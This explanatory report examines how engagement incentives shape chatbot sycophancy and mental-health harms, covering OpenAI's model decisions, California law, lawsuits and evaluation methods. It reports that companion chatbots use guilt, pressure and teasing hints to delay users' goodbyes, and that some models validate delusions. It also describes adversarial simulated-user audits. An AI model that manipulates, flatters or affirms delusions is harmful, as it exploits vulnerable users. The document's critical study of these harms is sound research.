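In an August 2025 statement about what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI wrote, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well." It added that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. The company reasoned that people who get real help will return and subscribe.

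Two months later, Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he said the company was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

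OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong described the company's aim as "healthy engagement". She said OpenAI was building ChatGPT to help users thrive, and that it watches whether they return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

The memo does not strictly contradict the August statement, which had acknowledged that OpenAI watches return visits. But setting a target gives staff a reason to raise the number that merely watching it does not. The memo also linked weak demand to the safer model, so staff could easily have concluded that the model had to be somewhat less cautious.

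There were other ways to reach the 5% target. According to Search Engine Land, users had also complained that GPT-5 was less helpful with simple tasks. Fixing that would attract people without validating anyone's delusions.

The evidence that followed is mixed. Gizmodo reports that around the time of the memo, OpenAI announced it would allow ChatGPT more personality and permit erotica for verified adults. In November OpenAI released the warmer GPT-5.1, which did worse than its predecessor on the company's mental-health test. But GPT-5.2 Instant, released in December, scored 99.5% on that test, so pressure to grow did not cause a lasting decline on OpenAI's own measure.

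### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and within days Sam Altman said paying customers could keep the old model. He also said OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

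On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said some Plus and Pro users had wanted more time to move work such as brainstorming to a new model, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It added that later models offered a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

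Quiroz-Gutierrez puts that share at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its roughly 900 million weekly users, the number would be about 900,000.

The figure also understates demand, because people on the free plan could not choose GPT-4o. If, hypothetically, 5% of users paid, the 0.1% of all users who stayed with GPT-4o would be 2% of those who had the choice. But they may have valued its writing or familiarity, so even 2% would not measure demand for validation.

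Some users valued their relationship with GPT-4o. One wrote on X that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o made them feel it. Others tried to build their own versions, using GPT-4o through the API. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, said such users were losing a support system and might grieve as they would for a friend.

OpenAI gave way on retiring GPT-4o when many paying customers objected, then refused later, when few of them still used the model and it had a warmer replacement to offer. OpenAI was therefore willing to refuse, but by then it had little to lose. The refusal was also incomplete, since *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the model would remain available in the API, where a developer could still build a companion on it.

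### Chatbots that delay a goodbye

Companion apps provide more direct evidence of pressure to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users say goodbye. Across three datasets, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and more often in longer ones.

The researchers then tested six apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and said it was leaving. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and looked for replies that used guilt, pressure or a tempting hint to delay the exit. PolyBuzz did this in 59% of replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did.

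De Freitas and colleagues tested whether manipulative farewells keep people chatting. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones, and people could then leave or stay. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

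| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at something left to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm in roleplay | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

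The hint kept people longest and did not make readers more likely to want to quit. Customers may therefore turn against a clingy chatbot but keep using a subtler one, so a company can't rely on complaints to detect the problem. In a third experiment, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of chatting and after 15.

People who stayed longer were not necessarily enjoying themselves. The hint kept people chatting by making them curious, and some of the other replies drew angry answers. In a sample of people who wrote again after a chatbot's manipulative farewell, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

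Han and colleagues found that models trained to earn heart reactions from Meta's users became quicker to say goodbye. This finding helps separate the effects of rewarding engagement from those of rewarding approval. A company that rewards approval might remove the hooks that keep users chatting, while one that selects for longer sessions might keep them.

An extra 82 seconds is little for one person, but a company would notice the total. Suppose an app has 10 million chats a day and users say goodbye in 11.5% of them. If the hint always worked as well as it did in the experiment, it would add about 26,000 hours of use a day.

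None of this proves that the companies designed the replies to keep people from leaving. Users write most of Character.AI's characters, and a model could have learned clingy goodbyes from fiction. The study also did not measure whether people came back the next day or whether the chatbots affirmed false beliefs. A manipulative goodbye can keep someone in a harmful conversation without being a validation failure itself.

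### Does the incentive explain the failures?

If the engagement incentive causes validation failures, the failures should vary with how products earn money. Tests of how apps respond to farewells support this only weakly. The three apps with advertising tried to delay 43% of departures, compared with 29% for Replika and Character.AI, which the researchers did not list as having ads at the time. But Chai had ads and the lowest rate of the five. Flourish fits the prediction better, since it sold no premium add-ons and never tried to delay anyone. However, it is only one app, and its focus on wellbeing could explain the result.

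If engagement incentives are a cause, we would also expect companies to be slow to adopt safeguards that reduce use and quick to weaken them. The restoration of GPT-4o and the "Code Orange" memo fit this prediction. HH is a counterexample, since OpenAI withdrew that version within days even though people in the test had come back to it more often.

OpenAI argues that people return to a product because it is useful, which is true of much ChatGPT use. An assistant nobody returned to would probably be a bad one. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use it more often over time and for a broader range of tasks, as one would expect if they find it helpful. But the woman with the number plates adds as much to the return rate as someone who comes back for help with a spreadsheet.

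Companies have also made changes that reduced their chatbots' appeal. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less validating model that many customers disliked, and Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors. OpenAI has also sometimes grown more slowly than it hoped. The Information's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target* describes a missed goal, though competition could explain the miss as easily as caution could.

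Commercial incentives do not always favour validation. HH embarrassed OpenAI because its most vocal users hated the flattery. The danger is greatest when validation slightly pleases most users but seriously harms a few, because nearly all the customers a company hears from will be satisfied.

### Changing how companies choose models

Most of the safeguards companies adopted in 2025 did not change the incentive to keep users returning. A company can use retraining, routing, break reminders, alerts and referrals and still choose its models by how often users come back.

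OpenAI promised after the April update to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help if it asked people months later whether ChatGPT had been good for them, but counting who still subscribed would only measure retention.

In May 2026 OpenAI made a small change that could reduce engagement. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant stopped adding unnecessary follow-up questions when people wanted casual advice. The same release made more use of information about each user, and personal context has made models more agreeable in tests.

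A stronger measure would be to stop using return visits to decide which model to release. The company could instead compare models by how often people completed what they came to do, and withhold return rates from the decision-makers until they have chosen. Requiring every candidate to pass safety tests first is not enough, because the company could still choose the most validating model that passed.

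Georgetown Law (2025) lists proposed remedies, including separating revenue from decisions about model safety, requiring companies to document who authorised each release, and judging staff and leaders on safety as well as growth. The last proposal matters because an employee whose bonus depends on daily users has a reason to play down a colleague's doubts about safety.

Independent sign-off would make such doubts harder to overrule, provided the reviewer could stop a launch. A board may not be independent enough. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, nine of the 11 directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI also sit on the board of its for-profit business. An outside reviewer would need access to the rejected candidate models and the test results, because they couldn't tell from the released model alone what the company had passed over.

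Companies could also publish the figures they used to choose which version to launch. OpenAI's usage reports describe its customers as a whole, but readers would need to know whether the chosen version raised return visits most among people who showed signs of delusion or dependence. OpenAI already estimates how many users show such signs, so it could probably calculate this.

### California's SB 243

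California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, began with a rule aimed at engagement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) describes a July 2025 draft that required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. The draft also required regular audits by an independent third party.

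Neither rule is in the law that Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 13 October 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) imposes these duties instead:

- **Crisis protocol.** A company must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.
- **Disclosure.** It must tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.
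- **Minors.** If it knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to AI, and by default remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling minors to engage in sexual conduct.
- **Reports.** From July 2027, it must report each year how many crisis referrals it issued and what protocols it uses.
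- **Lawsuits.** Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had objected to the engagement rule on free-speech grounds. It argued, as quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025), that the government would have to show a compelling interest and draw the rule narrowly, and that it was not clear chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify restricting adults. It is unclear from the published analyses whether this objection led lawmakers to drop the rule. According to another California Legislature analysis, the bill lost some supporters because of the late amendments.

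The dropped rule might have prohibited a companion chatbot from answering a user's goodbye with a tempting hint. It probably would not have stopped a company from releasing whichever model brought people back most often, because it covered the chatbot's conduct rather than the company's choice of model.

The final law would do little to help the woman with the number plates, because she is an adult, she knows she is talking to a machine, and the crisis protocol covers suicide and self-harm but not delusions. The annual reports may also be hard to interpret, since a rise in referrals could mean better detection or more users in distress. The July draft would also have made companies count how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide, which is closer to a measure of harmful replies.

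In the same month, Newsom vetoed another bill, AB 1064, whose author said it targeted "addictive engagement" among children. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), Newsom worried that its restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using chatbots altogether. Tech Policy Press reports that TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, thanked him for the veto.

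Lawmakers returned to the subject in 2026 with SB 1119, a bill on companion chatbots and children's safety. It passed the state Senate 39–0 before an Assembly committee considered it in July, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

### Investigations and lawsuits

The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm, among other things. This kind of inquiry collects information and need not lead to a case, but it can obtain internal records that outside researchers never see.

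In a December 2025 letter, 42 attorneys general asked 13 AI companies to commit to changes by 16 January 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*. One request was to separate revenue from decisions about model safety. Gizmodo points out that the letter had no legal force, although it could help states show later that they had warned the companies.

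In June 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy, advertising and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). These records are the most likely to show whether the engagement incentive shaped the model. If staff knew that a version was more validating and released it because users came back more often, the records should contain evidence of that.

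Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026; Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states accuse the company of making false claims about safety. They cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company worked to increase engagement and build dependency. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

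The states also argue that the harm was foreseeable. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of it "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020, she and her colleagues had debated the risks of Replika, a companion app that then ran on OpenAI's technology and that some distressed users had come to depend on.

Liability can change the incentive only if its expected cost exceeds what the company would gain. Suppose a more validating update would earn a company an extra $200 million, with a 5% chance of leading to $1 billion in damages. The expected cost is $50 million, so a company that cared only about money would release it. Holding the update back would make financial sense only if the chance exceeded 20%.

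Penalties can be large, but they arrive slowly. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media, and to stronger child-safety measures. A company can see within weeks whether an update has raised return visits, whereas no court had decided the Raine family's case more than a year after they filed it.

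## Testing whether a safeguard worked

A company can count return visits within weeks of an update. Finding out whether a safeguard reduced validation failures takes more care, because the model, the product and its users may all have changed in the meantime. A fair before-and-after test has five steps:

1. Decide what counts as a failure before seeing any results.
2. Test the product people actually use, with its own instructions, filters and memory.
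3. Include long conversations and several kinds of user.
4. Repeat the test, because companies change their models after release.
5. Check whether the harm has moved to another product, group of users or type of reply.

The first step matters because experts disagree about what a good reply is. A reply that tells the woman with the number plates there is no code fails the criteria of Reese and colleagues, but the Princeton-led audit *LLM Spirals of Delusion* counts such pushback as good behaviour. A company that chose its measure after seeing both scores could present almost any change as progress.

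Raters' expectations can also affect their scores, so they should rate replies blind. Clinicians did this in a study of ChatGPT's web app, according to the study's preprint. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that all three versions tested had high rates of inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies. GPT-5 did better than the free product, which most people use. Testing a company's best model can therefore overstate how well its chatbot responds to most users.

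### The Princeton-led audit

The audit compared ChatGPT-4o with ChatGPT-5 in early October 2025. It used 14 opening messages about conspiracies, pseudo-science, and experiences typical of psychosis or mania. A language model called Kimi K2 then played the user for 20 turns. The researchers tried each opening message on both models, through both the chat interface and the API, for a total of 56 conversations. Two research assistants graded every reply for four good behaviours, including pushback and referral, and four bad ones, including sycophancy and reinforcing delusions.

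In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much negative behaviour as ChatGPT-5, after weighting for strength. But ChatGPT-5 showed only slightly more positive behaviour. It still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply, was more likely to flatter the user than to push back, and rarely corrected the user.

Testing only through the API would have made this threefold drop look roughly sixfold or larger, because ChatGPT-4o did worse through the API than in the chat interface and ChatGPT-5 did somewhat better.

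OpenAI's documentation presents the two API models as suitable for evaluating ChatGPT, so the researchers had good reason to expect similar results from the API and the chat interface. The chat interface may add a system prompt, filters and routing, but the audit could not separate their effects. The interface made one model look better and the other worse, so evaluators can't apply a standard correction to API results.

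Averages also don't show when the models referred users to help. In the chat interface, the two models did so about equally often, but ChatGPT-4o did so most near the start and ChatGPT-5 most near the end. ChatGPT-5's pattern is safer for someone whose delusion is getting worse.

A count also can't show whether a referral worked. In one conversation, the simulated user agreed to call 988, then kept chatting while describing an ambulance ride and arrival at the hospital. ChatGPT-5 responded positively, as if the events were happening in real time.

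The researchers also compared their API results with a mid-August test of the same 14 prompts. In August, ChatGPT-5 had shown about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. By October, positive behaviour exceeded negative by a similar margin. ChatGPT-4o had changed little.

OpenAI's retraining of GPT-5 with clinicians could explain this reversal, since the new version reached ChatGPT on 3 October and the API model was meant to match the one in ChatGPT. If so, the audit provides some outside support for OpenAI's compliance figures. But the researchers say only that they ran their tests in early October, so they may have tested the older version. Evaluators should record the exact date and model version for every test, and repeat the test after each update.

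The audit had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface. The researchers used temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next, so the audit did not measure any effect of memory. Their two graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 for overall positive and negative behaviour.

### How support can reinforce an illness

A chatbot that is safe for one kind of user may be dangerous for another. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues tested this with a system called SIM-VAIL in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026). They combined five psychological vulnerabilities with six things a user might want from a chatbot into 30 profiles. They then ran each profile three times with each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations.

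A language model played the user and tried to draw out a harmful reply without directly asking for dangerous instructions. Each conversation ended when the simulated user succeeded or after ten turns. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour. Because the simulated users were trying to cause failures, the scores do not measure how often failures happen in ordinary use.

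The researchers were looking for what they call vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops, in which a normally helpful reply reinforces the process behind a particular illness. For example, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) might ask a chatbot whether they locked the door. Reassurance brings relief, but the doubt returns and they ask again. Someone who fears abandonment might be comforted when the chatbot says it will always be there, and come to depend on it. Praise for a bold plan could make someone with mania feel more urgency.

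Users with psychosis or mania received the most concerning replies, followed by users with depression or insecure attachment, which involves a fear of abandonment. Users with OCD received the least concerning replies. Replies were most concerning when users glorified an extreme state, sought to depend on the chatbot, or wanted permission or help to do something risky, and least concerning when users wanted reassurance.

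The safety of the chatbots' replies also depended on the combination of a user's condition and what they expressed or sought. When depressed users glorified their suffering, the chatbots did more to enable self-harm. Users with OCD generally got safer replies, except when they sought dependence or help with a risky plan. A company that tested its chatbot only with anxious users seeking reassurance could therefore miss the worst failures.

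Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. All nine models have since been superseded, so their ranking is now less useful than the differences between users.

The scores also depended on which model ran the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 1.02, when Claude models played the user and judged the replies. Its score worsened to 1.9 when GPT-5 did both jobs. That was still better than the 3.02 that the runner-up, GPT-5, had scored in the original test, but GPT-5's score might also have changed if the researchers had retested it, and they retested only Claude.

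A small change in how a user responds can make a chatbot fail more often. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers, including many variants of the same scenarios. When the chatbots had no special instructions about teenagers, failures involving diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points if the teenager pushed back on an answer. This happened with more than 80% of the chatbots. A test in which every user accepts the first answer would make these chatbots look safer than they are.

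### Can a language model replace a clinician as judge?

Tests this large depend on automated judges. To check theirs, Weilnhammer and colleagues collected 488 ratings of chatbot replies from 27 clinicians. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the clinicians' ratings, higher than the correlation of 0.41 between two clinicians' ratings of the same replies.

Disagreement among clinicians limits how closely any judge can match one of them. If their disagreements are random, we can estimate the judge's correlation with the average of a very large panel by dividing 0.49 by the square root of 0.41, which gives about 0.77. The true figure would be lower if clinicians differ systematically, for instance over whether to challenge a delusion.

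Two automated judges correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.91 on the main measure of risk, so they were consistent, but they could share the same mistakes. One judge also agreed well with a psychiatrist who scored whole conversations, but he had helped design the test. An automated judge therefore seems good enough to compare versions across hundreds of conversations, but not to decide alone whether a particular reply was safe.

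### Correcting a reply early

Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested whether correcting one reply could improve the rest of a conversation. They identified the first reply in a conversation to score at least 7 for concerning behaviour. From that point they continued the conversation twice, once with the original reply and once with a calmer version, and compared 482 such pairs.

The correction made the chatbot's next reply less concerning, and the benefit lasted through the five turns tested without clearly fading. But the benefit was small, with an estimated difference of 0.41, apparently in points on the 10-point scale.

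This is stronger evidence for long-conversation drift than a correlation in chat logs, because the two versions of each conversation were identical until the researchers changed one reply. However, the judge could see the earlier messages when it scored the later ones, so the bad reply may have led it to rate everything that followed more harshly, even if the later replies were no worse.

The researchers suggest that a product could detect the first risky reply and rewrite it before the user sees it. A live version would probably achieve less than the experiment, because it would miss some risky replies and rewrite others unnecessarily. Checking each reply would also add a delay.

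### Comparing instructions for distressed users

Aquilina and colleagues compared several safeguards on the same four open models. The table shows how adding text before each reply affected three outcomes. The last two columns give the change in odds for distressed users without a delusion, compared with no added text.

| Text added | Fewer delusions confirmed? | Odds of enabling harm | Odds of a referral |
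|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion check and guidance | Yes | × 0.51 | × 1.91 |
| Delusion check only | Not clearly | No clear change | No clear change |
| Distress rating and guidance | No | × 0.50 | × 1.71 |
| Distress rating only | No | × 0.36 | × 1.88 |
| Guidance only | No | No clear change | No clear change |
| Fixed safety prompt | Not clearly | No clear change | × 1.71 |
| Summary of the chat | No, possibly more | No clear change | × 0.61 |

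A company that measured only harmful help to users without delusions would choose the distress rating, even though it does little for delusional users. The delusion check with guidance is the better choice for the woman with the number plates.

Without added text, a delusional user's odds of getting a referral were 57% lower than another user's. With the delusion check and guidance, the best option, they were still about 29% lower, and the narrowing could have been due to chance.

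Aquilina and colleagues suggest replaying identical histories or generating alternative replies from the same point, much as Weilnhammer and colleagues did, so that no safeguard is tested on an easier conversation than the others.

### A change in wording is not a change in belief

A safeguard can change what users write without changing what they believe. The March 2026 study *AI Psychosis* shows how easily a test could confuse the two. Its researchers built simulated users from the Reddit posts of frequent posters in communities about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feelings of unreality. Each simulated user then exchanged messages with a chatbot for 34 turns.

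The researchers scored each message from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language. The scores tended to rise over ordinary conversations but fell when the chatbot received the user's latest score before each reply. Two people read 100 of the conversations, and their judgments about the direction of change mostly matched the scores, so the wording probably did change.

But the software that produced the scores was trained on posts from those communities and on posts about subjects such as cooking, engineering and DIY, so a score could fall because the conversation had changed subject. If a chatbot persuaded the woman with the number plates to talk about dinner, her score might drop even though she was still certain about the code. Her score might also rise after she recovered, if she described how frightening her old belief had been.

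The chatbot also received the score that the researchers used to judge its success, so it may have steered users away from certain words without making the conversation healthier. The simulated users were language models imitating people's writing, so the experiment could not show whether a person's belief had weakened.

The researchers acknowledge that their score does not directly measure the strength of a belief, distress or wellbeing. They suggest comparing it with PANSS and PSYRATS, two established scales for psychotic symptoms. Testing belief would also require asking real users, ideally weeks after the conversation, how certain they are, how much time the belief takes up and whether they are acting on it.

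### What happened to people?

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published figures on hospital admissions, deaths or how often people sought help before and after any of the 2025 safeguards. Tests of a model can show that its replies improved, but not that fewer people came to harm.

The closest data come from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports on the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. The researchers classified 28 of them as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. The chatbot seemed to have worsened existing symptoms in 64% of these cases and rarely seemed to have started new ones.

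Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. If cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have appeared after the release. The researchers point to GPT-4o's sycophancy, but chatbot use was also growing, and clinicians may have become more likely to ask about it. Comparing cases before and after May 2024 also can't tell us whether safeguards that companies introduced more than a year later worked.

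Even a large improvement would be hard to detect at one hospital. Those 24 cases amount to about 12 a year. Suppose there were 12 cases in the year before a safeguard and 6 in the year after. If both years were equally risky and the 18 cases were split randomly between them, the second year would have 6 or fewer about 12% of the time, so the drop could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a halving would take about four hospitals of this size, each with a year of data before the safeguard and a year after. Detecting a 20% drop would take almost 30 hospitals.

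Researchers would also need to read the records carefully. The Vanderbilt study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, searched records for terms such as "ChatGPT". Besides the cases it counted, it found 28 patients who had delusions about AI but whose records showed no evidence that they had used it. Including them would have doubled the number of cases.

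The low rate may explain why clinicians' impressions differ. In Harvard's *What to Make of AI Psychosis* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous says he expected a wave of patients in his clinic that never came. At Vanderbilt's rate of about one patient in 7,700, a clinic could easily see none. Seeing none would not mean that the harm was imaginary or that safeguards had prevented it.

The reports that Morrin and colleagues studied could also make a safeguard look more successful than it was. Most of the dated cases began between April and September 2025, just before OpenAI retrained GPT-5. The data ended on 2 February 2026, so someone who fell ill in December had little time to recover enough to report it, and their family had little time to connect the illness with a chatbot. An apparent fall in cases in late 2025 could reflect this delay. Four reports described deaths by suicide, but they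 were unverified and can't be used to calculate a death rate. Morrin and colleagues want future monitoring to follow people over time and relate harm to model releases and updates.

Hospital records miss people who never seek treatment. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people, nearly all of whom had been diagnosed with a mental health condition at some point, yet 15.3% had received no professional care in the past year. The study examines how the chatbot behaviour people describe relates to the outcomes they report, adjusting for distress and suicidal thoughts. This can identify behaviour worth investigating, but it relies on memory and doesn't compare people before and after a safeguard.

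Asking people what they did after a chat can help to evaluate referrals, because a log of the chat would not show this. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis, one participant was frustrated that the AI mostly kept telling them to call a helpline. Many participants did something positive afterwards, such as seeking professional or peer support, and 16% said they went to sleep. The study did not test whether a particular safeguard changed what people did.

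Some harms would not show up in hospital records or in tests for dangerous replies. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people, which can develop even when the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. Evaluators should ask about these harms too, because they may come before a crisis.

### A trial that could answer the question

Companies could learn much more by introducing a safeguard in different regions at different times, in random order. They could invite users in every region to answer questions about their symptoms, sleep, contact with other people and any help they had sought. With permission, independent researchers could also check hospital records. Everyone would eventually get the safeguard, and the regions still waiting for it would serve as a comparison.

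The four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues shows that randomised trials of chatbot behaviour are feasible. A similar trial could compare two acceptable safeguards, such as different ways of offering a referral. It would have to exclude people in immediate danger or give them extra help.

The researchers would also need to follow people rather than accounts. If a safeguard drives the woman with the number plates to a more agreeable chatbot, she will disappear from the first company's figures and the safeguard will appear to have worked. The same would happen if she rebuilt GPT-4o through the API, as some users did after OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT.

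Harm can also change form within the same product. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that making a chatbot more empathetic could reduce openly harmful replies but make users more dependent on it. If a trial measured only delusions and suicidal thoughts, a user who now spoke only to the chatbot could still count as a success.
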